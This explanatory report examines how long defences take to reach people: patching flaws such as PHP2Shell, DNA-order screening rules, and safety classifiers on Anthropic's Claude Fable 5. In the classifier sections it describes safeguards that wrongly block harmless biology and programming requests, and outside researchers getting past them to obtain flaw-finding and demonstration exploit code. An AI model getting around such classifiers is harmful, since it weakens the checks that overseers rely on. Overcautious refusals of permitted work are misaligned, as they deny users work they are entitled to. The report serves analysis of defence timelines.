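The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody has used in an attack. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in a single monthly update, more than in the whole of 2025. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that attackers were already using one of them. An administrator still has to find that fix quickly among the 1,413, but the mean of −7 days describes the other 1,412 flaws poorly.

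A negative value means that faster patching could not have protected the first victims. Patching may not help them afterwards either, because an intruder who got in before the patch can stay after it. Kutscher describes malware called BRICKSTORM that survives standard clean-ups on network devices and has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. For the first victims, the lead time therefore includes finding and removing the intruder.

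Installing a patch quickly still protects people who would be attacked later, and they usually far outnumber the early victims. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company saw thousands of attempts to use the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and eventually millions (Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what the maintainers changed, so each release increases the danger for anyone who doesn't install it at once.

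Once the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has evidence that attackers are using a flaw, it orders federal civilian agencies to deal with it by a fixed date. It allowed three days for the PHP flaws, 14 for the one in VMware and four for one in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and build software. GitLab had patched that flaw on 10 September, and the security company watchTowr saw somebody probing for it the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Maximum Severity Flaw in GitLabs*. Private companies don't have to meet these deadlines, and a median of 43 days suggests that many take much longer.

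### Project Glasswing

The AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About 50 partners received access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, and used it to search their own software for flaws. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The head start would then end between December 2026 and June 2027, though it could end sooner, judging by AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading models.

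In late May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about seven weeks. By June, it was calling the checking, reporting and patching of flaws the new bottleneck. That month, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the discoveries had led to a patch. He also found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

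Almost five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger of individual flaws that Anthropic had begun to publish with the company's claimed total of 26,153 findings.

| Status | Findings | Share of all findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet in the ledger | 23,417 | 89.5% |
| In the ledger, apparently not yet reported to a maintainer | 191 | 0.7% |
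| Reported, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 0.9% |

Anthropic's dashboard shows 421 findings patched, more than twice the 202 in the ledger. The ledger may be out of date, since Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk. But Anthropic's separate lists of official vulnerability numbers don't match the main ledger either, and Garrity suspects that Anthropic produced the ledger partly with AI and didn't check it enough.

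On either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the findings, so the disagreement matters less for lead times than it seems to. Even at the dashboard's rate of about 84 fixes a month, fixing them all would take about 26 years. That projection is crude, because Anthropic wants to speed up the later stages, some partners already use the model to write patches, and many of the findings may not need a fix.

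It is also unclear how many of these flaws matter. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are genuine, because the ledger lists more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is a bit unfair, since withdrawing a report takes much less time than writing and testing a patch.

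Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, so he has a commercial interest in showing that other companies' lists are unreliable. Anthropic has the opposite interest. But most of his figures come from Anthropic's own pages, and Anthropic agrees with his main point, saying in the ledger that human review is the slowest step.

Some of the head start is already gone. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. That did no harm to users, but it shows that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait for review. Attackers can find them independently too.

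### The October 2026 wave

Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that the name "Black October" lumps together very different problems, including critical flaws, hacked companies, faulty encryption keys and a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool. The table covers the main flaws that needed a patch.

| Product | Disclosure and patch | First reported attack | What was exposed |
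| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitLab, first flaw | 12 October | None confirmed by 13 October | Unpatched customer-run servers on versions 19.2 to 19.4 |
| Windows Shell | 13 October | Before the patch | Users who open a malicious file or link |
| PHP | Announced 20 October, patched 21 October | Attempt on 17 October, break-ins on 23–24 October | 32.5 million services nearly a week after the patch |
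| GitLab, second flaw | 21 October | No date reported | Customer-run servers on 12 years of releases |
| Check Point security gateways, through the PHP flaws | About 23 October | 30 October | Gateways without the new fix |

GitLab gave both flaws the highest possible severity score. Help Net Security's *GitLab admins urged to patch critical RCE flaw (CVE-2026-97229)* (2026) covers the first, and SC Media's *GitLab patches 10.0 flaw in its CE and EE products* reports that researchers at the security company Rapid7 had reproduced the attack by the following day. Administrators who updated on 12 October had to update again nine days later, because the second flaw affected versions as far back as 7.0 and needed its own patch (Network Security Magazine's *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026)).

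PHP's release went wrong in several ways within a day. Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, reconstructs the events by the hour in *PHP2Shell*. The flaws' official numbers leaked on the afternoon of 20 October. The foundation responded that evening by announcing the patch and moving its release from 22 to 21 October. Half an hour after the announcement, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The next morning, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix more than six hours early, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it. By 14:00, when PHP released the patch, tools named after the flaws had sent requests from more than 100 internet addresses. Not all of these requests were hostile, and senders labelled about a third of those Fastly recorded over two days as defensive checks.

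The time-to-exploit was −4 days, meaning before the patch, if an attempted attack counts, and +2 days if only a confirmed break-in does. An Amazon *honeypot*, a decoy server set up to attract attackers, recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker knew about the flaws, and it was unclear whether the early attempts would have worked on a real server. But the PHP Foundation's director said there was no reported exploitation before the fix.

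Those break-ins hit 25 firewall and management servers made by Palo Alto Networks, in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The security company Dream traced them to a group it believes is linked to China, and Palo Alto Networks confirmed the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. The attackers had measured the memory layout of nine versions of the firewall's software, but only about 10% of their attempts succeeded (Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*). They also relied on a Linux flaw that had been public since May and still worked on these machines five months later.

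Makers of devices that contain PHP had to release their own fixes. Check Point's customers had about a week to install its fix before attackers began breaking into its gateways on 30 October, mainly in Israel. Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Check Point Gateways to Deploy TSGA Backdoor* (2026) reports that the attackers installed a backdoor and then erased files on the servers behind the gateways.

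Three weeks after the patch, the mass attack that many people feared had not come. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and quotes experts who think the threat was overblown. Palo Alto Networks' researchers withdrew an early claim that attackers had used the flaws to break into a European government agency. But SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that another security company, Trail of Bits, said it had an unpublished attack that worked on ordinary server setups. If so, the difficulty of the attack gave extra time to users who were slow to install the patch, and they can't count on that with the next flaw.

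Some organisations protected themselves by taking websites offline, including the Metropolitan Police in London, Dutch government services, parts of Wikipedia and Australia's cyber security agency, whose site carried its advice on the flaws. Disconnecting a server takes minutes and works against almost any remote attack, which makes it the quickest broad defence. But people lose the service while the server is disconnected, so organisations cannot rely on this for the 71 days a fix takes.

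Patching slowed within days. About 4.3 million services moved to a safe version on 22 October and as many again the next day, but by 26 October the daily number had fallen to about 346,000. Censys' totals are rough because more than half of all PHP services hide their version, and some suppliers fix an old version without changing its number, so the count of vulnerable servers includes some that are safe. Administrators who had not finished the first round of patching faced a second on 19 November, when PHP patched another 18 flaws, seven of them critical, although those seven need unusual settings to work (Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

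### How much of this was AI?

AI helped to find the PHP flaws. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that Calif used OpenAI's models and Wiz used its own. People still played a large part. One consultant told ITPro that a human decided where to look, and people decided how to fix the flaws. Microsoft also credits AI-assisted searching for its record number of fixes.

The evidence that AI found the other flaws is weaker. A researcher known as joaxcar reported GitLab's first flaw through the company's reward scheme. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* says AI was "probably" used to find GitLab's second flaw and a serious flaw in the programming language Java that Oracle fixed the same week. eMudhra, the Indian company that had issued the faulty encryption keys, said only that somebody had "possibly" found them with AI.

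Less is known about the attackers. Dream found signs of AI tools among the files of the group that broke into the firewalls, including Anthropic's Claude Code and software set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This suggests that AI helped the attackers, but doesn't show how much time it saved them. Fastly watched one scanning tool go from version 4.0 to 7.2 in about 11 hours, but couldn't say whether AI had written any of the tools it saw. Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* cites firmer evidence from elsewhere, a Reuters report that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies.

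AI is also a doubtful explanation for the long fall in Mandiant's averages. Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. The mean had already reached −7 days by 2025, before the models of 2026 existed, though AI may well lower it further.

AI has clearly increased the number of flaws that people have to deal with. Google's researchers found that the monthly rate of newly disclosed flaws doubled in 2026. The same few maintainers and administrators have to handle them all, so more discoveries can lengthen the lead time for each patch even if attackers get no faster.

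### The slowest users

Millions of the servers still open to PHP2Shell run versions that PHP's developers no longer support. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that about 24 million of the roughly 43 million services that reveal their version run PHP 8.1 or older. The most common version, 7.4.33, belongs to a release line that got its last regular update four years ago. About 1.6 million services report a version from 2019.

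The PHP team made an exception and published fixes for three of the unsupported versions, but only as source code, which users have to build into a working program themselves (*News Archive* (2026)). Some suppliers offer ready-made fixes. Everyone else has to move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting an old website that nobody now understands. Their lead time is the time this move takes, and many have put it off for years. More website owners will soon be in this position, because support for PHP 8.2 ends on 31 December 2026.

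Small organisations often can't install a patch themselves. A shop that rents space on a shared server has to wait for the hosting company to do it. Other organisations rent a whole server but have nobody to look after it. Nearly a week after a PHP patch came out, 80% of the roughly 80,000 addresses at the German hosting company Hetzner that revealed their PHP version were running a vulnerable one.

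Patching industrial equipment can take even longer. A factory or water plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to change any software, and the equipment's manufacturer may have to approve the change first. Attackers don't face these delays. After somebody attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets in October, researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to develop working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the real attackers used AI.

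The public figures are little help in judging how quickly poorer countries patch. Censys ranks countries by their number of vulnerable services, which puts the United States, Germany and France first simply because they host so many services. A country with few servers could have patched almost none of them and still rank near the bottom. Old equipment and a shortage of specialists would slow patching in poorer countries, and early access to the best tools is also uneven. Glasswing's expansion added partners from only a little over 15 countries, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers to need such tools.

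Users who can't patch for years need protection that doesn't depend on the patch. The Palo Alto Networks break-ins affected about 0.02% of the company's customers, those who had left the firewall's management page open to the internet. Closing that page to the internet is a broad defence that takes little effort, and any of those customers could have done it years before anybody found the flaws.

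## How long does it take to update DNA-order screening and detection classifiers?

Microsoft and its partners took ten months to update the software that screens DNA orders, almost as long as the first Covid-19 vaccine took to reach authorisation. American rules requiring federally funded laboratories to buy from companies with government-tested screening will take full effect only in October 2027, four years after two Microsoft researchers first wrote up the weakness in the screening software. AI companies can change the filters on their own models within weeks, but those filters don't affect people who use a different model.

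### How DNA companies check an order

A researcher who needs a gene sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company first compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fulfils, delays or rejects the order. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis a choke point because it turns a digital design into something physical. A would-be attacker needs the DNA regardless of which AI model, if any, they used for the design.

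Comparing orders with a database works best when a dangerous order resembles a sequence already in it. AI protein-design tools make that less certain, because they can propose unfamiliar sequences for proteins that may do the same job as a known one. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used an open-source AI tool to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands got through. The tests took place on computers and did not show that any variants would have been harmful.

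### What the ten months covered

The ten-month figure comes from Microsoft, and the published dates allow for a longer period. *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz's page about the research, lists a technical report by Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann on the problem and its possible remedies, dated 27 October 2023. *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies had written and shipped their fixes before the study appeared, so the fix took at most about 23 months from the date of the technical report.

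The team fixed the software before publishing, as people who find software flaws usually try to do. But the design tool was open source, so someone else could have run a similar test during those months.

Updated software can now flag dangerous proteins even after an AI tool has altered their sequences, but it still relies on proteins already known to be dangerous. One expert who commented on the study for the UK's Science Media Centre said that predicting entirely new harmful proteins remained a significant challenge. Updating a database doesn't solve that problem, because nobody has an example to add.

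Further updates are likely, and the need for the next one may already be visible. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and could help in developing treatments, but they show that AI can contribute to designing a whole virus as well as a single protein. The Hindustan Times article argues that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. If every update takes ten months, a screening system will be behind the newest design tools much of the time.

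The DNA patch was probably easier to distribute than the PHP patch. There are far fewer DNA companies than web servers, and a DNA company that buys its screening from a specialist can get the patch from that specialist without understanding the flaw. But the patch does nothing at a company that doesn't screen. Many large companies screen voluntarily, and a customer turned away by one can try another company.

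### The legal part of the lead time

A government can require every company to screen DNA orders, but the United States took 16 years to reach a rule that covers only some customers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from its start as voluntary guidance. The later dates come from ASPR's government page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats.

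| Date | Step in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | The government publishes voluntary guidance |
| 2023 | It revises the guidance, and an executive order makes screening a condition of research funding |
| 29 April 2024 | The White House releases a framework for that condition |
| 5 May 2025 | A new executive order tells agencies to revise or replace the framework |
| About August 2025 | Deadline for the replacement |
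| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement takes full effect |

The replacement for the 2024 framework took 18 months to write and will take another 11 to bring in. During those 18 months, companies could not be sure what the government expected of them. The 2024 framework was due to widen its definition of a dangerous sequence on 13 October 2026. Until then, a sequence counted if it resembled an entry on a government list. Afterwards, companies would also have to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they did. The wider definition would suit AI-designed proteins much better, but companies would have to judge the function of sequences they might never have seen. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.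 The White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the change was due.

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier has to verify its customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

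The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. When the *Science* study came out, James Diggans, one of its authors, could cite only a 2023 order that encouraged manufacturers to screen buyers (AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025)). Under the policy, new machines will have to refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in use but doesn't require them to (Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

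NTI calls the system workable but objects that it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and according to the policy, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip it. Nothing requires suppliers to screen every customer, but Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will lead them to do so, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to obtain DNA for an attack. Drew Endy of Stanford University said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funds for it.

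Only Congress can extend the duty to every supplier, and bills are pending in both chambers. NTI wants Congress to merge them, pass the combined bill early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules. Even on that schedule, the department would not issue the rules until early 2028, and suppliers would then need time to comply.

Other countries' rules also matter, because customers can order from abroad. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which wants screening on the agenda of the American–Chinese talks on AI. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread faster through trade than through diplomacy, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have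 to meet them. That argument is weaker while the rules bind only buyers with federal money.

The funder Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030, which give some idea of how long people in the field expect this work to take. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by then, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if suppliers meet these targets, up to a fifth could still be selling without checks, so the paper also recommends that governments and companies avoid publishing anything that would let a criminal identify them.

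### How developers build a classifier

A *classifier* is a program that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does with email. AI companies use classifiers to monitor their most capable models. Each one is a smaller AI system that reads the conversation and blocks the main model when it detects a request or answer it has been trained to treat as dangerous.

Building a classifier begins with deciding what to block, which is often the hardest part because a question about growing a virus may come from somebody making a vaccine. The developer writes rules that separate acceptable requests from dangerous ones, collects or generates examples of both, and trains the classifier on them. Testers then measure how many harmful requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, and others try to trick it. The developer usually revises the rules or examples several times in response to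 the results before putting the classifier into use.

Much of this work goes into reducing false alarms, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer can block fewer harmless requests by making the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more dangerous ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes better rules and examples.

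Training may take only hours or days because the classifier is small. Three changes that Anthropic made to one model's safeguards in 2026 suggest that the other stages take much longer.

| Change to the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| Making them strong enough for a public release | "The past few months" before 9 June |
| Blocking one newly reported way around them | At most 18 days, including talks with the government |
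| Reducing false alarms in biology | "Several weeks", finished 59 days after release |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update to a detection classifier. Staff rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Several weeks is a fair estimate for improving a classifier, but building one in an unfamiliar field would take longer, because Anthropic started with a working classifier and a clear complaint from its users.

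### Claude Fable 5

Since April, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing because of the model's hacking skills. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, which was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new model that was still restricted.

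Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards (Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026)). It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. But a technical breakthrough is unlikely to explain the release, because only a week had passed since 2 June, when Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched with were strong but imprecise. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of the model that they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

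According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to also treat many probably harmless requests as risky, and called this a *safety margin*. In biology, this margin covered almost everything, so someone who asked Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result might get an answer from the older model. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

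A developer can therefore shorten a classifier's lead time by accepting more false alarms at first and reducing them after release. Until then, the false alarms disrupt users' legitimate work, most of all for people in the blocked field. Two months after launch, Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Problems with the safeguards emerged within three days. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned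 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the danger as small. It reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. It also says the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only in the safety margin, where they block requests that are unlikely to do harm, and did not reach the skills that set Fable 5 apart. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The paper adds that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but this is also Anthropic's description of their findings.

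Anthropic first sent some risky prompts to a weaker model as a stopgap (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*). It then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A later version, Fable 5.1, produces 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Made with Fable 5.1*), partly because Anthropic now lets people use the model to find flaws, though still not to write attacks.

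Nobody knows how the 18 days divided between engineering and negotiation, but some of the delay came from having no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would take into account how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says it would start putting temporary measures in place for the most serious cases as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

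Anthropic expects people to keep finding ways around its classifiers and says that making any model immune is probably impossible. By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal bypass of Fable 5, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Finding a universal bypass would take an attacker much more effort than finding a narrow one, and Anthropic might notice the attempts. The classifiers also give Anthropic time to respond, if its own testers or friendly researchers find the worst bypasses before attackers do.

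### Where a developer's classifier stops working

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, replace a classifier and switch the model back on because every request passed through systems it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this because users run the model on their own computers. Anthropic's classifiers, however good, also cannot stop someone from misusing another company's model.

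A developer's classifier therefore protects the public from a dangerous capability only until an open-weight model has it too. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. Once they catch up, the classifier still prevents misuse of the developer's own model, which may remain better or easier to use, but a determined attacker has an alternative. Months of work on a classifier can provide only a few months of protection, though defenders may badly need that time to patch their software. The Amazon case is a small example of this limit. If other models could already write the demonstration code, blocking it in Fable 5 hindered attackers very little.

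DNA screening doesn't have this weakness, because the supplier receives the order whichever model the customer used. ChinaTalk makes a similar case for screening in China, where developers release more of their models openly and safeguards on the models are harder to enforce. A screening update can remain useful for years after a classifier has lost most of its value, provided somebody maintains it and customers can't buy from suppliers that don't screen.

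Detectors of synthetic media, which try to recognise AI-generated pictures, video and speech, also work outside the model. A bank or a social network can run one on whatever it receives, including the output of open-weight generators. But a detector is trained on examples, and a new generator may leave traces that differ from those in the training data. The detector's developers can't collect examples from a new generator until it exists, so its first fakes may arrive before the update that would catch them. A detector's good score on last year's fakes is therefore weak evidence that it will catch this year's. Banks can also call a customer back on a known number before moving money, which works without an updated detector.

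## Which stages of fielding a defence can AI shorten?

A defence passes through several stages before it reaches the people who need it, and speeding up one stage saves only the time that stage used to take. When the stages follow one another, the lead time is the sum of their lengths, each divided by its own speed-up:

L = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

Each t is the normal length of a stage, and each s is how many times faster it has become. A stage that nobody has sped up has an s of 1, and the lead time can't fall below that stage's length however fast the others get. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a designer who used it in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors.

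The table applies the formula to an invented vaccine that normally takes 300 days.

| Stage | Normal length (days) | Design 10× and review 2× faster | Trials 2× faster | Everything except trials 10× faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Animal tests | 38 | 38 | 38 | 3.8 |
| Making trial doses | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Human trials | 150 | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Review | 30 | 15 | 30 | 3 |
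| Production and delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 300 | about 283 | 225 | 165 |

Halving the length of the trials saves 75 days, while much faster design and review save about 17 days combined. If the trials stay the same length, the vaccine misses the 100-day target by 65 days even when every other stage is ten times faster.

Stages can also overlap, which makes the total time shorter than the sum of the stages. If the manufacturer makes the trial doses while the animal tests are running, the two stages together take 40 days instead of 78. If production accounts for half of the last 40 days and the factory does that work during the trials, the total falls by another 20 days. The vaccine then takes 242 days, although no stage has become faster. Overlap also changes how much time AI can save. Shortening the animal tests from 38 days to four would save nothing here, because the trial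 doses would still take 40 days to make.

The formula also leaves out failure. Suppose each candidate vaccine has a 50% chance of working, and the developer learns whether it works only when the trials end on day 230, then has to start again if it failed. It takes two attempts on average, so the average lead time is 530 days. If better design raised the chance to 75%, the average would fall to about 377 days, saving about 153 days even though the design stage itself lasts only two days. The benefit is smaller when developers test several candidates at once, as Pfizer and BioNTech did, but the example suggests that AI could shorten lead times more by improving designs than by producing them faster.

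### Vaccine design and laboratory tests

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in 36 hours, so AI can save little time at the design stage. It may save more by shortening the years of earlier research that made such a quick design possible.

Predicting a protein's shape is the best example of a step that AI can shorten. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins in a regular scientific competition rose from about 14% to 32%. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) calculates that, at that rate, predictions would not have reached the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold has already achieved until the 2070s. A vaccine developer facing a virus from a little-studied family could start from a predicted structure when nobody has measured the real one. But a predicted structure doesn't show whether a vaccine based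 on it will protect people.

CEPI hopes AI will make vaccine design both faster and more successful. *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* gives the example of H5N1 bird flu, which doesn't yet have the mutations it would need to spread easily between people. Any design work researchers finish before the virus acquires those mutations won't count towards the lead time.

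Published claims about AI and vaccines so far mostly describe what AI might do. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (2026) says AI is already accelerating the discovery and design of countermeasures, but says only that it "could" significantly shorten development. CEPI (2026) lists shorter timelines among its aims for AI in a five-year strategy that begins in 2027. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*, the 100-day goal still requires faster design, more efficient animal and human studies, and better manufacturing.

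In the laboratory, AI can help researchers choose which candidates to test, so that they waste fewer animals and less time on poor ones. The animals still need time to respond to a vaccine. Analysis also had little to do with the delays in the Bundibugyo outbreak, when researchers had too few places to run animal tests and lacked permission to move blood samples across borders.

### Human trials

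Before a clinical trial can begin, someone has to write a protocol that sets out who will take part and what the researchers will measure. In late 2025, CEPI and the health organisation PATH began to assess whether AI could speed this up (Wairimu 2026, *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*). Writing protocols faster would help in an outbreak, particularly if the regulator and ethics committee then asked for fewer corrections, but it would not shorten the trial itself.

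An efficacy trial compares vaccinated people with a control group and waits for some of them to fall ill. If the groups are the same size and the vaccine is useless, each new case is equally likely to come from either. A vaccine that halves the risk of illness makes a case twice as likely to come from the control group. Researchers need about 90 cases to detect that difference reliably. A vaccine that cuts the risk by 90% makes a case ten times as likely to come from the control group, and about 12 cases are enough. (Both figures assume a 2.5% chance of mistaking a useless vaccine for a good one and a 90% chance of recognising one that works.)

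Suppose that each group has 20,000 people, and that one unvaccinated participant in 5,000 falls ill each week. The control group then has four cases a week. With the weaker vaccine, the two groups together have six cases a week, and the trial takes 15 weeks. With the stronger one, they have about 4.4 cases a week, and the trial takes less than three weeks. A better vaccine can therefore shorten its own trial, which is another reason to care more about how good AI's designs are than about how quickly it produces them.

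AI might shorten a trial's wait for cases by helping researchers choose a site where more people are catching the virus. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat lists surveillance and predictive modelling among the areas that AI is improving. If a better forecast led a team to a district with twice as many infections, the wait would halve. The team would still need trained staff, refrigerators and a safe road there.

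Real trials need more than the bare minimum of cases, and they must also check for side effects. For Covid-19 vaccines, the US Food and Drug Administration wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine needed two doses three weeks apart, so the schedule took about 80 days, not counting enrolment. It would have taken that long even if infections had come in fast enough to prove efficacy in a fortnight.

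Regulators could accept a blood marker of protection instead of infection counts, as CEPI's 100-day plan assumes. AI could search data from earlier vaccines for candidate markers. Researchers would still have to show that a marker predicts protection by comparing it with actual infections, preferably before the emergency. For a virus with few past outbreaks, the data may not exist.

Another option is a human challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate healthy volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus. This requires far fewer people, and researchers don't have to wait for an outbreak to reach them. But such a trial requires informed consent and a low risk to volunteers, so it would be very hard to justify for a virus as deadly as Bundibugyo, which has no proven treatment. Blood markers and challenge trials don't need AI, but either could save more time than all the AI-assisted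 design in the table.

### Review, manufacture and delivery

Regulators took 23 days to authorise the first Covid-19 vaccine after its trial results. AI might shorten this by checking data for errors or comparing an application with earlier ones. But regulators are legally responsible for the decision, so they have to understand the evidence well enough to defend it. Even if an AI system summarised the evidence in a minute, the stage would still take two weeks if regulators needed that long to verify the summary.

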